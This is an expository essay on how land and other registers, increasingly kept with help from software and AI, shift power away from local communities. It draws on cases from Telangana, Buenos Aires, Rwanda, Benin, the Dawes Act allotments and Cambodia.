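# AI-maintained registries and the shift of power away from local communities

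## What a register does and how AI enters it

A register is an official list of people, property or conduct that others rely on, whether or not they are required to. Examples include land registers, voter rolls, welfare databases and credit files. The office that keeps a register is its registry. Whoever controls the entries has some control over who can sell a field, vote, borrow money or collect a benefit. For most of history, the knowledge behind the entries came from local verifiers, meaning local people such as village officers, county clerks and neighbours. Central databases have taken over much of the work of verification, and AI systems now do parts of it. In an AI-maintained register, AI systems create, match, correct or cancel entries, with or without human approval. Registries are not yet fully automated. They combine clerks, ordinary software that follows fixed rules and, in some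 places, machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from examples.

Salaarnagar, a hamlet of about 100 families in the southern Indian state of Telangana, had trouble with its land register before any AI was introduced. Jabbani Srisailam and his two brothers inherited 4 acres and 18 guntas there from their father (a gunta is a fortieth of an acre). After the state moved its land records onto a web portal called Dharani in 2020, the brothers found 20 guntas of their land listed under the name of their cousin Bhagyamma. She made no claim to it, and *In Salaarnagar, a slow undoing of Dharani errors under Bhu Bharati* reports that, according to Srisailam, she had no objection to giving it up. The family's agreement could not change the entry. Officials surveyed the plot, but the brothers were left waiting for their passbooks, the state-issued booklets that farmers show as proof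 of ownership.

Local knowledge had not protected another family in the same hamlet decades earlier. Palle Venkataiah, a landless Dalit (a member of the castes once treated as untouchable), was a child when a powerful man from their own community acquired his family's plot through a fraudulent registration. Venkataiah saw no point in petitioning the new survey: "They will ask me to show some documents. We never had any." Anyone comparing central and local record-keeping therefore cannot assume that the village was fair to begin with.

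### How far a record binds

Registers differ in how much legal weight courts give their entries. In the weakest kind, an entry is only evidence. Under a deeds system, the registry files documents, which can prove that someone lodged a deed of sale on a certain day but not that the seller owned the property. A careful buyer therefore traces the earlier deeds back.

At the next grade up, the law presumes that the entry is correct, and anyone who challenges it in court carries the burden of proof. India combines the two arrangements. Verdictum's *Registration Of Document Recording Purchase Of Immovable Property Doesn't Confer Guaranteed Title* reports the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Samiullah v. State of Bihar* (2025) that Indian law registers documents, not titles, and that a registered deed raises a presumption of ownership that a rival can rebut. Buyers sometimes search through thirty or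 more years of deeds. The judges blamed this system for much of the country's land litigation and estimated that property disputes make up 66% of all civil cases.

At the top grade, the entry is conclusive. Croucher (2008) recounts in *Delenda est Carthago* that Robert Richard Torrens brought this system into South Australian law in 1858 to free proof of ownership from the uncertainties of past dealings. The law firm Lavan describes the Western Australian version as "title by registration", in which registering an interest in land cures earlier defects, with very limited exceptions. Statutory wording that the High Court of Australia quoted in 1934 makes the certificate of title "conclusive evidence" and lets the owner hold the land free of any burden not shown on the register, except in cases of fraud. Registration itself creates ownership, so if the registry enters the wrong person and no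 exception applies, that person owns the land. The person who lost it may have to settle for compensation from the registry, known as an indemnity.

Both kinds of system are in wide use. *DLS / PCC 2026 Survey* (Neocleous, 2026) covered 30 European cadastre and land registry bodies (a cadastre is the official map and list of land parcels). Twelve described their system as Torrens, five as deeds, and most of the others as mixed. The difference matters for automation because a mistaken machine-made entry in a deeds register is faulty evidence that a court can disregard, while the same mistake in a conclusive register can transfer land from one person to another.

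The legal grade can also understate what a register does in practice. Dharani, Telangana's land portal, did not give conclusive title. Yet the loss was immediate for farmers in Ranga Reddy district who found in 2021 that a state industrial corporation had replaced them on the portal. Kanamoni Ganesh, a farmer who still had his passbooks, said in Article 14's *As Telangana Industrialises, Names Of Hundreds Of Farmers Disappear* (2022) that he could no longer get crop loans or the state's farm payment of Rs 5,000 per acre each season, because banks and welfare offices relied on the portal. For Ganesh, the portal was already an authoritative record, meaning one that settles a question in practice or in law, so that anyone who disagrees with it must prove it wrong.

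### De Soto, Scott and Ostrom

The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto (2001), in *The Mystery of Capital*, made the best-known case for bringing the property of the poor into formal registers. De Soto estimated that people in developing and former communist countries held $9.3 trillion of "dead capital", houses and land that they could use but could not pledge or sell beyond a circle of acquaintances. A title describes the asset in standard terms and ties it to an owner and an address, so that a lender who has never seen the house can accept it as security. (Later studies of titling programmes have given this prediction about credit only weak support.)

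De Soto wrote that one property law for everybody moved the legitimacy of ownership "from the political context of local communities to the impersonal context of law". Owners no longer needed their neighbours' goodwill to keep what they had, but they became traceable, and creditors and authorities could fine them, place liens on their property or downgrade their credit. De Soto argued that Western systems put the security of transactions ahead of the security of ownership. Protecting owners was not their main achievement, in de Soto's view, since squatters and even mafias protect their assets quite efficiently. Torrens registers give transactions such strong priority that a buyer who relies on the register can defeat an earlier owner who did nothing wrong.

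The political scientist James C. Scott saw a gain for the centre where de Soto saw release from restrictive local arrangements. Scott uses "legibility" to mean how far a distant authority can see and count people and land in standard categories. Coyle (2022), in *Socializing Data*, quotes his line that legibility implies "a viewer whose place is central and whose vision is synoptic". In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online journal Cato Unbound, Scott explained the idea with a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it goes to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Each name is clear to those who use it, but an ambulance dispatcher needs one name that no other road shares, so the state calls it Route 77. That name works for strangers but no longer tells anyone where the road goes.

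Simplification of this kind does little harm on a road sign, but it did more in the forests of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials recorded the woods only as a yearly yield of timber. Their tables left out the fodder, thatch, medicines and firewood that villagers took from the same trees. Foresters then replanted to suit the tables, with a single species in straight rows. Yields held up for nearly a century, then fell steeply because the soil was exhausted. Land registers risk similar omissions when they record customary tenure, meaning land rights based on local rules and recognition. These rights are often unwritten, and often shared, seasonal or overlapping. A form with one box for "owner", for example, has no space to record a neighbour's right to graze animals after the harvest.

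Names raise the same difficulty. Scott treats the permanent surname as a state invention that officials needed for tax rolls and deeds but small communities did not. In a recent case from Telangana, reported by the People's Archive of Rural India, Mudavath Badya, aged 80, had bought two acres some forty years ago, but the portal listed him as "Badya Lambada", after his community, the Lambada. He could not collect the state farm payment while the error remained.

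Scott acknowledged that people can abuse local knowledge. Pre-modern officials depended on what he calls a "local tracker", somebody who knew the place and was willing to share that knowledge, and the tracker could manipulate them. Local elites also kept their communities opaque on purpose. In a reply in Cato Unbound (2010), the economist Brad DeLong pressed this point, arguing that a state cannot protect people it cannot see. His example was a late Roman landlord, Flavius Apion, whose armed men beat tenants who displeased him. The objection is fair, but the example also supports a more pessimistic reading, because Apion headed the emperor Justinian's bureaucracy and a better list of tenants would have gone to him.

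Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied communities that share resources such as a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation system. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, she found that the rules users had developed over long periods were often subtler than outsiders realised, and that monitoring and enforcement worked better when insiders did them. The summary table *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists features that long-lived arrangements had in common, including penalties that rise with the seriousness of the offence, quick and cheap local places to settle disputes, a government that does not challenge the users' right to make their own rules, and several nested layers of organisation.

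Many villages do not meet these conditions. Ostrom found that rules dictated by powerful insiders have less legitimacy, just as rules from outside do. But the conditions suggest a way of registering land that neither de Soto's argument nor Scott's rules out. A national registry could record the outer boundary of a community's land and leave the rights inside it to the community. How much authority leaves the village depends largely on whether the registry does this or requires one named owner for each parcel.

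### How much land is still off the register

Most of the world's land has yet to go through this process. *The status of land tenure and governance* (2026), a joint study by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the International Land Coalition and the French research organisation CIRAD, reports that just over 35% of the world's land has formal documents. Another 55% has none, and the status of the remaining 10% is unclear. The 35% includes documented public land as well as private and customary holdings, so it does not measure how many people have documents. In 43 of the 63 countries that reported figures on this, fewer than half the population had legally recognised documents for their land.

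Customary holders occupy 42% of the world's land but have documented ownership of only 8%. Mapping has outpaced documentation. FAO's *New global report highlights slow progress in expanding secure land tenure* (2026) puts the mapped share of reported customary land at around 77%, though the mapping is often rough. The undocumented land has yet to receive a first official entry, and the method for recording it can still be chosen.

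About 1.1 billion people, 23% of the world's adults, think it likely or very likely that they will lose some or all of their land or housing within five years. The share was 19% in 2020. The evidence does not support reading this figure as a count of people who need a title. Besides displacement, the most frequent cause of the rise was lack of money for rent, mortgages, taxes or utilities, which no registry can fix. Insecurity also rose in high-income countries. In sub-Saharan Africa, few people have documents but many report feeling secure, and FAO, ILC and CIRAD accept that undocumented customary ownership can provide security.

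### Four jobs for software

Governments have hoped since the late 1950s that computers would give them a clearer view of society, and Coyle argues that big data and AI have revived that hope. Registry work divides into four jobs: reading old documents, matching records, judging claims, and changing or cancelling entries.

*Harnessing AI for Responsible Land Surveying and Administration* (Vos, Florijn and Spanjersberg, 2025) describes how the Dutch land registry, the Kadaster, reads the handwritten deeds in its archive, which goes back to 1832. A machine-learning system splits each scanned deed into lines and turns each line into searchable text. Where possible, the Kadaster trains its models first on open data for general patterns and then on a smaller set labelled by its own staff. A plain keyword search, which uses no machine learning, looks through the resulting text for easements, which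 are rights over somebody else's land, such as a right of way. Recognition errors still occur, so an employee must review and confirm every result. The original deed survives, so anyone who doubts the transcription can check it.

Matching is harder to check. Entity resolution software decides whether records in different databases refer to the same person or parcel, using either fixed rules (same name, same birth date) or a statistical score of how alike the records are. When it goes wrong, it produces a false match, joining an entry to another person's or parcel's record. In *Integrating AI and Land Registry Data for a Green European Future* (2026), Elena Prada of the European Land Registry Association proposes continuously cross-checking historical deeds, current titles and cadastral maps to find conflicts. That would be useful, but a conflict between two records does not show which is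 wrong. India's Supreme Court made the related point in *Samiullah* that if the paper record is inaccurate, the digital version "will simply perpetuate the flaw".

Software that judges claims has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to show, for example, that an applicant inherited a plot or that a household is poor enough for a benefit. Prada would have AI flag suspicious transactions and leave complex legal conflicts to people. Software that sorts people by inference should be treated with caution. Rinehart (2024), in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, cites a 2019 Pew survey in which 27% of Facebook users felt that the platform's advertising categories misrepresented them, and Facebook has more data on its users than most registries have on anybody. Errors in a registry are also more serious than badly targeted advertisements, because a family that is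 wrongly refused may lose its land or income.

Changing or cancelling an entry is the job with direct legal effect, and under a conclusive register it can end a right.

Today's systems mostly read and match, and even that is far from universal. In the survey by Neocleous, 8 of the 30 European bodies were using or piloting AI or machine learning to validate parcels. Twenty monitored data quality with automated checks of some kind, 22 with manual verification or field inspections, and only four with periodic external audits. In practice, matching can also become judging. If software flags several hundred mismatches and the clerk who has to clear them accepts every flag, the software has in effect judged those claims.

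### Five questions for any register

How much power moves with a record depends on arrangements that vary from one register to the next, and five questions bring them out.

1. **Who writes the entry?** It may be a village officer, a contractor's employee, the owner or a program.
2. **Whose evidence counts?** Venkataiah's family had tilled its land for generations. A registry that accepts only documents has excluded such a family before anyone looks at the claim.
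3. **Who can change it?** In Telangana the village revenue official once could. By 2022, Article 14 reports, only data-entry operators at a software company could do so, and farmers had no access to them.
4. **How does an error get corrected?** Rectification, the correction of a wrong entry, may take a request to the registry, a fresh survey or a lawsuit, and the wrong entry may or may not stand in the meantime.
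5. **Who pays for the error?** Some registries pay an indemnity. Gaddamidi Rajeshwari and her husband Ramulu, who bought 1.28 acres in Telangana in 2018 and then found the plot missing from the portal, told the People's Archive of Rural India that they had missed about Rs 40,000 in farm payments. A counsellor who works with farmers in the district thought they were unlikely to get the arrears.

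## Buenos Aires, Rwanda and Benin: what titles did for those who received them

Governments that put undocumented land on a register usually promise the occupants safer homes, better farms and access to loans. The promise is hard to test, because families with money, schooling or connections are more likely to apply for a title and to get one. If they later live in better houses than their untitled neighbours, the title may not be the reason. Economists avoided this problem by studying Argentina, where lawsuits decided who got a title; Rwanda, where a pilot scheme stopped at an administrative boundary; and Benin, where villages drew lots.

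### Buenos Aires

In 1981 about 1,800 landless families, organised through a Catholic chapel, occupied wasteland in San Francisco Solano, on the southern outskirts of Buenos Aires. They divided it into regular urban plots so that it would not become a shantytown. They believed the state owned the land, but it was made up of thirteen tracts with different private owners. The families resisted several attempts by the military government to evict them. In 1984, after the return of democracy, the provincial congress passed a law that expropriated the owners, with compensation, to give the squatters title.

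Galiani and Schargrodsky (2010) recognised in *Property Rights for the Poor* that the way titles were then allocated resembled an experiment. Eight owners accepted the government's 1986 offers, and the squatters on their tracts received titles in 1989. The other five owners sued for more money. One case ended in 1998, and the squatters on that tract received their titles that year. The other four cases were still in court when Galiani and Schargrodsky wrote, and the families on those tracts were living there rent-free but without title.

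The squatters took no part in the lawsuits, and in 1981 they could not have known which owners would sue. The government's offers were similar per square metre across all the tracts. The contested tracts did have more co-owners (2.2 on average, against 1.25), often from the same family, which probably made it harder for them to agree on an offer. None of this depended on the people living on the land, so which neighbours got titles was almost random. The first occupants in both groups had about six years of schooling, and the average size of their plots differed by only 3%.

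The researchers left out families who moved in later, because they might have chosen their plots knowing which ones would get titles. Interviewers dated each household's arrival by asking where its first occupant was living when Diego Maradona scored his "Hand of God" goal in the 1986 World Cup. Of the 467 households in the main 2003 survey, 313 had arrived early enough.

A team of architects then assessed the houses from outside. Half of the untitled houses had walls of good quality, and a title raised that share by 20 percentage points. Titles also raised the share with good roofs by 15 points from 32%, the built area by 12%, and the architects' overall score for appearance by 37%. Titled families did not own more refrigerators or television sets, so extra wealth does not seem to explain the better houses. More likely, a title made money spent on the house safer and easier to recover in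 a sale.

Titled households also had about one member fewer than the untitled average of 6.06, mostly because fewer grandchildren, siblings, in-laws and other relatives outside the nuclear family lived with them. Galiani and Schargrodsky suggest that a secure house can replace a large family as insurance for old age, and that people with a title find it easier to turn away relatives who want to move in. Families who got their titles in 1989 went on to have fewer children. Those children were 0.69 school years ahead of the untitled group, and 53% of those aged 18 to 20 had finished secondary school, compared with 26% in the untitled group. Families who got their titles in 1998 showed no gain in schooling. The secondary-school result therefore rests on a small group, and it is statistically significant only at a looser threshold than researchers normally use.

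Titles did not change household income or the employment of household heads. The families were still very poor, and 94% of the surveyed households fell below the official poverty line. Only 4% of the families with 1989 titles had ever received a mortgage, and the titled group was no more likely than the untitled group to hold a bank account or get other loans.

In *The effects of land titling on the urban poor*, Cameron, Whitney and Winters (2015) reran the analysis and got the same results, which also held up under other statistical methods. They could not check how the variables had been built because the original questionnaires and raw data were unavailable. They found that the housing improvements came mainly from plots whose first occupant was a man, and from plots whose first occupant had finished at least primary school.

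The former owners were unlikely to evict the untitled families in the comparison group, because the expropriation could not be challenged and the courts had only to settle the price. The families still did not know when their titles would come, or whether new squatters might try to take their plots. The study therefore measures what a title added to possession that was already fairly safe by squatters' standards.

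This may help explain a contrast with Peru, which issued titles to more than 1.2 million urban households between 1996 and 2003. In *Entitled to work*, Field (2007) compared regions that the programme reached at different times, and households with and without strong ownership rights beforehand, and estimated that titles substantially increased working hours. Families without titles had been keeping adults at home to guard the property, and a title freed them to take jobs elsewhere. In Solano, the law already protected the occupants, so they may have spent less time guarding their homes before they received titles.

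The findings on housing are similar in the two countries. *Property rights and investment in urban slums* (Field, 2005) found that home renovation in Peru rose by more than two-thirds, and that families paid for most of it without borrowing.

### Rwanda

Rwanda's programme was much larger and aimed to register every parcel in the country, an estimated 11 million. Rwanda is the most densely populated country in mainland Africa, and disputes over land had contributed to the tensions before the 1994 genocide. A 2005 law recognised land that people had acquired under custom but made registration compulsory. The state owns the land, and holders receive leases of up to 99 years that they can sell, mortgage or leave to their heirs.

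*Environmental and Gender Impacts of Land Tenure Regularization in Africa* (Ali, Deininger and Goldstein, 2011) describes how Rwanda's pilot of 2007 and 2008 registered land. Locally trained surveyors walked each parcel's boundaries with the owner and all the adjoining neighbours, and marked the lines on an aerial photograph. If nobody disputed the parcel, the neighbours signed a claim receipt. Officials copied the names of everyone with an interest in the land, including women and minors, into a registry book, and displayed the information publicly for at least two weeks. If nobody objected, they registered the parcel, and the holder could collect a certificate for 1,000 Rwandan francs, then less than two dollars. The work cost roughly $9 to $11 per parcel in the pilot and later about $5, compared with $20 to $60 in conventional programmes that donors considered successful. Much of the saving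 depended on neighbours supplying and checking the evidence.

The pilot covered four cells, Rwanda's smallest administrative units. In 2010, Ali and colleagues surveyed 3,554 households just inside and just outside the pilot cells' borders, and compared households within a kilometre of each other. They had too few urban observations to say much about the pilot cell in Kigali, so their results come from the three rural cells.

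Households inside the pilot area were almost 10 percentage points more likely to have started building or maintaining terraces, bunds and other defences against soil erosion, about twice the change on the other side of the area's border. Among households headed by women, the effect was around 19 points. Respondents were also 9 points more likely to know who would inherit a parcel, and daughters gained nearly as much as sons, though not in households headed by women. But the perceived risk of expropriation by the state did not measurably change.

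The programme's effect on wives depended on whether their marriage was registered. Rwandan law protects the property rights of women in registered monogamous marriages, but not those of women in customary, religious or polygamous marriages, or of women who live with a partner unmarried. About 76% of the couples in the sample had a marriage certificate. Among women without one, the programme lowered the probability of being a recognised owner of the household's land by 8 percentage points. Among women with one, it raised that probability by about 9 points, a difference of 17 points. Ali and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that many younger couples put off formal marriage because they could not afford a proper ceremony. The programme could thus write an existing inequality into the land register, with a couple too poor for a wedding ending up with the land in the man's name alone.

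The evidence from Rwanda is weaker than that from a true experiment. There was no survey before the pilot, and *Formalizing Rural Land Rights in West Africa* (Goldstein, Houngbedji and colleagues, 2015) notes that the pilot cells may have received other government help at the same time. The journal version of the Rwanda evaluation, *Environmental and gender impacts of land tenure regularization in Africa* (2014), which Markus Goldstein also worked on, says only that the programme "seems to have improved" land access for legally married women. The 2011 version reported a fall in land sales, while Goldstein and colleagues summarise the published article as finding no effect on land markets or credit. In either case, registration did not set off the wave of distress sales that critics of titling had feared.

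### Benin

Benin's programme, the *Plans Fonciers Ruraux* or rural landholding plans, produced the first large randomised trial of land registration. According to *Certified to Stay?* (Botea, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025), the programme targeted 1,543 villages, of which 1,235 applied and 576 met the conditions, which included support for the right of women and girls to inherit land. Public lotteries then selected 300 of the eligible villages. The researchers followed 3,507 households in 291 villages, of which 193 had won the lottery and 98 had lost.

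Villagers first mapped their own land by settling disputes in front of their neighbours, agreeing who held what under custom, and setting cornerstones at the edges of each parcel. Landholders were then supposed to receive certificates, but by March 2015, four years after the programme closed, they had received only 14,558 of an expected 65,175. Land officers blamed high fees, long distances to the town hall and lack of information. Some institutions, including microfinance banks and tax authorities, refused to recognise the certificates.

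Farmers responded to the boundary stones before they received certificates. Goldstein and colleagues found that, two years after the work began, households in the chosen villages were 39 to 43% more likely to grow perennial cash crops and to plant trees, which take years to pay off. *Formalization without certification?*, the 2018 article that followed, reports a shift towards long-term investment of 23 to 43%. Harvests had not yet improved. Households headed by women left more land fallow, which they had avoided because relatives may treat fallow land as vacant and take it. Women also moved some of their farming from the newly marked land to less secure plots outside the village, to guard those plots.

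The gains were clearest for widows. A widow in rural Benin traditionally keeps her place by living with a son who inherits, or by marrying her late husband's brother. Botea and colleagues studied 310 households already headed by widows in 2011. Four years later, 80.5% of those in villages not selected for the programme still lived in the same village. The programme raised that figure by about 12 percentage points overall and by 21 points for widows with no son living with them, but had no significant benefit for widows with a son at home. The researchers also report a 23% higher rate of staying among women widowed after 2011, but the overall effect for this group is not statistically significant, and only the effect for those without a son at home is.

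These widows were able to stay at least partly because the programme changed who made decisions in the village. A land committee was the main body for land questions in about 5% of villages that lost the lottery. Winning raised that share by 52 percentage points, mostly because villages that had lacked any land institution now had one, though committees also replaced some village councils and councils of elders as the main body. The main body was also far more likely to be elected, and the chance that it included a woman rose by 44 percentage points from 8%. The committee kept the documents and settled disputes, so authority over land moved to new people but stayed in the village. It is uncertain how well this would work elsewhere, since every village in the trial had volunteered and declared support for women's inheritance.

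People who used land that belonged to someone else gained less. The programme was meant to record secondary rights, such as a tenant's or a wife's right to farm a plot, but Goldstein and colleagues note that the teams concentrated on ownership. Male household heads in the winning villages were more likely to say that registration made landlords and women more secure, but they were not more likely to say this about tenants or migrants.

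### Where the gains went, and why loans did not follow

Steven Lawry and colleagues systematically reviewed 20 quantitative and nine qualitative studies and found larger gains in farm output and income in Latin America and Asia than in Africa. They suggested that many African farmers already had reasonable security under customary tenure, so a document added less. They also pointed to poverty, which leaves farmers little to invest however safe their land is, and to limited public spending on things such as roads. Goldstein and colleagues add that African programmes often oversimplified customary rights and that central land offices could not deliver the titles.

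The trials in Rwanda and Benin fit the first explanation fairly well. Registration most helped the people custom had protected least, such as women heading households in Rwanda and widows without sons in Benin. It made little difference to people custom already protected, such as Beninese widows with a son at home. An average across all farmers can hide this variation, and a programme with disappointing effects on harvests may still determine whether some people keep their homes.

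The evidence goes against de Soto's prediction that titles would let the poor use their houses as collateral for loans. The Lawry review found no effect on credit, which broadly matches the results from Buenos Aires and Rwanda. But Ali and colleagues cite research from Thailand in which titles did improve access to loans, and a study from Latin America suggesting that such gains may go only to wealthier producers.

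A bank that lends against land needs to know who owns it and to expect that it can seize and sell the land at a reasonable cost if the borrower defaults. In Solano the legal process could cost more than the plot was worth, and a judge might well refuse to evict a poor family. Argentine banks also wanted borrowers with steady formal jobs and good wages, which few of the squatters had. The law barred the squatters from transferring their plots for ten years, which ruled out mortgages for that period. Some families probably did not want to risk the house on a business loan, which seems sensible given their incomes. A faster or more accurate register would not remove any of these obstacles.

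### How a register goes out of date

After land is first registered, owners die, divorce and sell. Unless somebody reports each change, the register still lists people who no longer hold the land. For *The Deregularization of Land Titles* (2016), Galiani and Schargrodsky returned to the Buenos Aires settlement in late 2010 to measure how common this had become. They took a random sample of 368 parcels that had been offered titles, asked residents who the real owner was, and compared the answers with the province's records.

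Ownership had not changed on 232 parcels. Of the 136 that had passed to a new owner, 106 no longer matched the register. These were 78% of the transfers and 29% of the whole sample, 12 to 21 years after families had fought hard for their titles. Death was the most common cause of the mismatch. Families had completed the legal steps in just 10 of 72 inheritances and 6 of 23 divorces. Buyers from outside the family registered a larger share, 13 of 33 purchases, perhaps because a stranger needs a document more than a son whose neighbours have known him all his life.

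Galiani and Schargrodsky describe one resident, Griselda, whose plot was in her mother-in-law's name. When the mother-in-law died, Griselda's husband could not afford the inheritance proceedings. The couple later separated because of his violence, but they could not afford a divorce either. He lives in a room at the back of the plot and still sometimes hits her. She has nowhere else to go. While the plot remains in his mother's name, they cannot legally divide it or share the proceeds of a sale.

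The fees explain much of this. The average parcel was worth about $11,700. Processing an inheritance of that value cost about $2,300, a divorce $2,440 and a purchase $3,184, more than seven months of the average household's income. A local estate agent estimated that a title added about 20% to the price of a house, or roughly $2,300 on an average parcel. By that estimate, the paperwork for a purchase cost more than the title added to the price, and the paperwork for an inheritance cost about the same as the title added.

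Galiani and Schargrodsky put the choice into a simple model. Let *v* be the yearly value of living in a house with full title, *c* the one-off cost of making the paperwork regular, and *r* the interest rate. Without regular papers the owner enjoys only a fraction *p* of *v*, and *p* shrinks with time as witnesses move away and documents go missing. Waiting another year saves the interest on the fee, *rc*, but loses the owner *v*(1 − *p*). It pays to wait until the two are equal:

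*v*(1 − *p*) = *rc*, or 1 − *p* = *c* ÷ (*v*/*r*).

*v*/*r* is the value of the house with secure title, so the right-hand side is the fee as a share of that value. If we use the average parcel price as an estimate of *v*/*r*, the share is about 27% for a purchase and 20% for an inheritance. A buyer would therefore put up with informality until it took away more than a quarter of the benefit of owning the house. In this version of the model, everybody eventually registers because *p* keeps falling. If the neighbours' recognition keeps *p* high indefinitely, some families will never register.

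Informal owners in Solano keep utility bills, school enrolment records, receipts for building materials and signed witness statements as papers of a kind. Sellers use private contracts, including one that transfers the building while admitting that the seller does not own the land. The estate office near the settlement often handles such sales. Knowledge of who owns what has partly returned to the neighbourhood, although a court would still start from the official register.

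Rwanda's rules created a similar problem. Holders paid 1,000 francs for a first certificate, but in early 2008 the government set a flat fee of 20,000 francs for recording a transfer, which could easily exceed a quarter of a small plot's value. The fee also applied to inheritances, which had previously been exempt. The law also forbade owners to divide farm parcels of one hectare or less, and the average parcel in the survey measured 0.28 hectares. Ali and colleagues warned that such fees could quickly push transactions back into informality. A decade later, Ali, Deininger and colleagues (2021) described "reversion to informality in Rwanda" as a problem the country needed to address.

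### What cheaper updating could mend

Lower costs would probably bring many missing transfers onto the register. Galiani and Schargrodsky suggest a deeds system for low-value plots, because officials would not have to examine every claim before recording it. Buyers would have less certainty, but they would have a record. Paralegals and law students could staff the office and help families with inheritances. This seems a reasonable trade-off for land worth $11,700, although some scholars doubt that deeds systems are cheaper once somebody has to sort out the papers.

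Automating the registry would not reduce the charges of lawyers, notaries and courts, which were among the costs in Argentina, unless the law also stopped requiring their services. A cheap form also cannot record a transfer that the law forbids, such as the sale of half a small field in Rwanda, or list a wife whose marriage the state does not recognise.

Clear land records can also lead to disputes. *Land titling and litigation*, a study of land reform in Benin, found that lawsuits increased among poorer households, who were likely to own land of lower value. Under custom, these families had left some rights vague because settling them cost more than the land justified. Registration required them to settle those rights, and some went to court as a result.

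Software that compared the death register with the land register could have flagged Griselda's plot within days of her death, at little cost, but somebody would still have had to decide who should own it next. If the registry had automatically entered the legal heir, the new owner would presumably have been her husband.

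## Native American allotments and Cambodian titles: how registration took land away

Families in San Francisco Solano kept their homes even when the register still listed a dead relative. Elsewhere, creating a register has caused people to lose their land. The United States divided shared tribal land into parcels that individuals could sell and counties could tax. Cambodia gave titles to about a million households but left out a valuable neighbourhood in the capital, which the city then leased to a developer.

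### Allotment on Native American reservations

The General Allotment Act of 1887, often called the Dawes Act, authorised the president to survey reservations and divide them among their residents. Reformers known as the "Friends of the Indian" believed that private property would assimilate Native people into American society. Land speculators and local politicians backed the law because it would open reservation land to white settlers. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) quotes President Theodore Roosevelt in 1901 calling the act "a mighty pulverizing engine to break up the tribal mass".

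Nobody on an allotted reservation could opt out of allotment. A head of household received 160 acres, and a single adult or an orphan received 80. People could choose their own plots, and a government agent assigned land to those who did not. The Meriam report, a 1928 study of conditions on reservations, found that people who chose often wanted plots near water, firewood or a wild food so that they could keep living as they had. The agents often knew little about the quality of the land because they visited only to make the allotments.

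The government then declared the remaining land "surplus" and offered it to outsiders. Because the law fixed the size of each plot, a head count largely determined how much land a tribe kept. On a hypothetical reservation of 500,000 acres with 1,000 households, plots of 160 acres would take up 160,000 acres and leave 340,000 for sale, even if the residents hunted or grazed animals on all of it. Congress decided how to spend the proceeds, which were meant for the tribes' "education and civilization".

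According to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*, the act treated allottees as "incompetent" to handle their own land. The United States therefore kept legal title as their trustee for 25 years. During that time, allottees could use their plots but needed federal approval to sell or lease them. They were then to receive the land in fee simple, the ordinary American form of full ownership. The reformers meant the waiting period to protect allottees from settlers who wanted their land.

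Congress weakened that protection in 1906. Project 1492's *Allotment Assimilation* explains that the Burke Act let the Secretary of the Interior declare an allottee competent, which gave the allottee citizenship and full ownership but also made the land taxable. An owner with little cash income might then have to sell the plot to pay the tax, or lose it for not paying.

In practice, the local agent of the Bureau of Indian Affairs decided whether an allottee was "competent" to hold full title. Dippel and Frye (2019), in *The Effect of Land Allotment on Native American Households*, compare the policy to a programme that pays people for changing their behaviour, since households had to prove their competence to get the title. Some allottees went to church or wore "civilized dress" to persuade the agent. Agents could have a reason to refuse, because keeping a valuable plot in trust let them control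 the income from it. The legal entry therefore depended on one official's opinion of a person's character. Allottees stayed under the agent's supervision unless they passed the test, and passing exposed them to buyers and tax collectors.

Tribes held about 138 million acres in 1887. By 1934, Project 1492 reports, they held 48 million, a loss of about 90 million. The National Library of Medicine's *1887* puts the loss slightly lower, at more than 86 million acres. Most of the lost land was surplus or ceded land, and most of the rest was land that individual allottees sold or forfeited. The initial division thus took more land than the later sales, but the trust period guarded only against the sales.

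### Allotted land today

By the 1930s the Bureau had come to oppose allotment, and the Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 stopped it. The act did not change land already in fee simple, but it kept the remaining plots in trust indefinitely, although Congress had designed the trust to last 25 years. The plots passed to the allottees' heirs in shares. If every owner left three children, a 160-acre plot would have 81 owners after four generations, each with a share equal to about two acres. The heirs own the whole plot jointly, so anyone who wants to build on it or lease it out may need to find and persuade dozens of relatives. This can leave nobody able to use the land even if the register lists every heir correctly, which the one in Buenos Aires did not.

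Dippel and colleagues measured how these restrictions affected land use by matching historical allotments to satellite images taken between 1974 and 2012. Agents had chosen which plots to release from trust and might have released the better land, so the researchers compared plots within two-mile squares, where the measurable differences in terrain and soil disappeared. They also used the original owner's year of birth, because younger children received their plots in later rounds and fewer of those plots had left trust when the policy ended in 1934. A birth date in the early twentieth century should have no direct effect on how descendants use the land now.

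In the current version of their study, Dippel and colleagues find that fee-simple plots are 13% more likely to be developed than neighbouring trust plots and have 35% more land in cultivation. Most of the farming gap already existed in 1974, but the entire development gap opened later, as reservation economies moved into tourism, services and manufacturing. In the 2020 version, they roughly estimated that full title is worth between $973 and $4,765 an acre. They attribute the difference to the number of co-owners and to credit, since a bank cannot take land as security if the owner has no right to transfer it. This evidence supports de Soto's argument about collateral more strongly than the evidence from Argentina or Rwanda did.

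These results do not show that Native families would have been better off if the government had released all the plots. Satellite images show buildings and wheat fields but not who owns them, and outsiders could buy fee-simple land. Since 1974, development on land that tribes own collectively has pulled ahead of development on trust plots as fast as development on fee-simple land has. Shared ownership therefore does not seem to be the obstacle, provided that somebody has the authority to make decisions. Dippel and colleagues conclude that either full individual ownership or a return to tribal control would be better than the present trust arrangement, and that each tribe should choose.

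New Zealand went through a similar process at about the same time. From 1865, its Native Land Court turned Māori customary tenure into titles that usually named ten or fewer owners for land a whole community had shared. The named owners could sell, and the others lost land they had never agreed to give up.

### Cambodia's million titles

The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, abolished private property and destroyed most of the country's land administration. In 2002 the government began a project to register land parcel by parcel, with money from the World Bank, Canada, Finland and Germany. Officials declared a commune an "adjudication area", surveyed it, displayed the results so that residents could object, and then issued titles. By 2009 they had registered more than 1.1 million parcels. The World Bank Inspection Panel, an independent body that investigates complaints about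 projects the Bank finances, found in *Cambodia* (2010) that the project had "undoubtedly" benefited about a million households.

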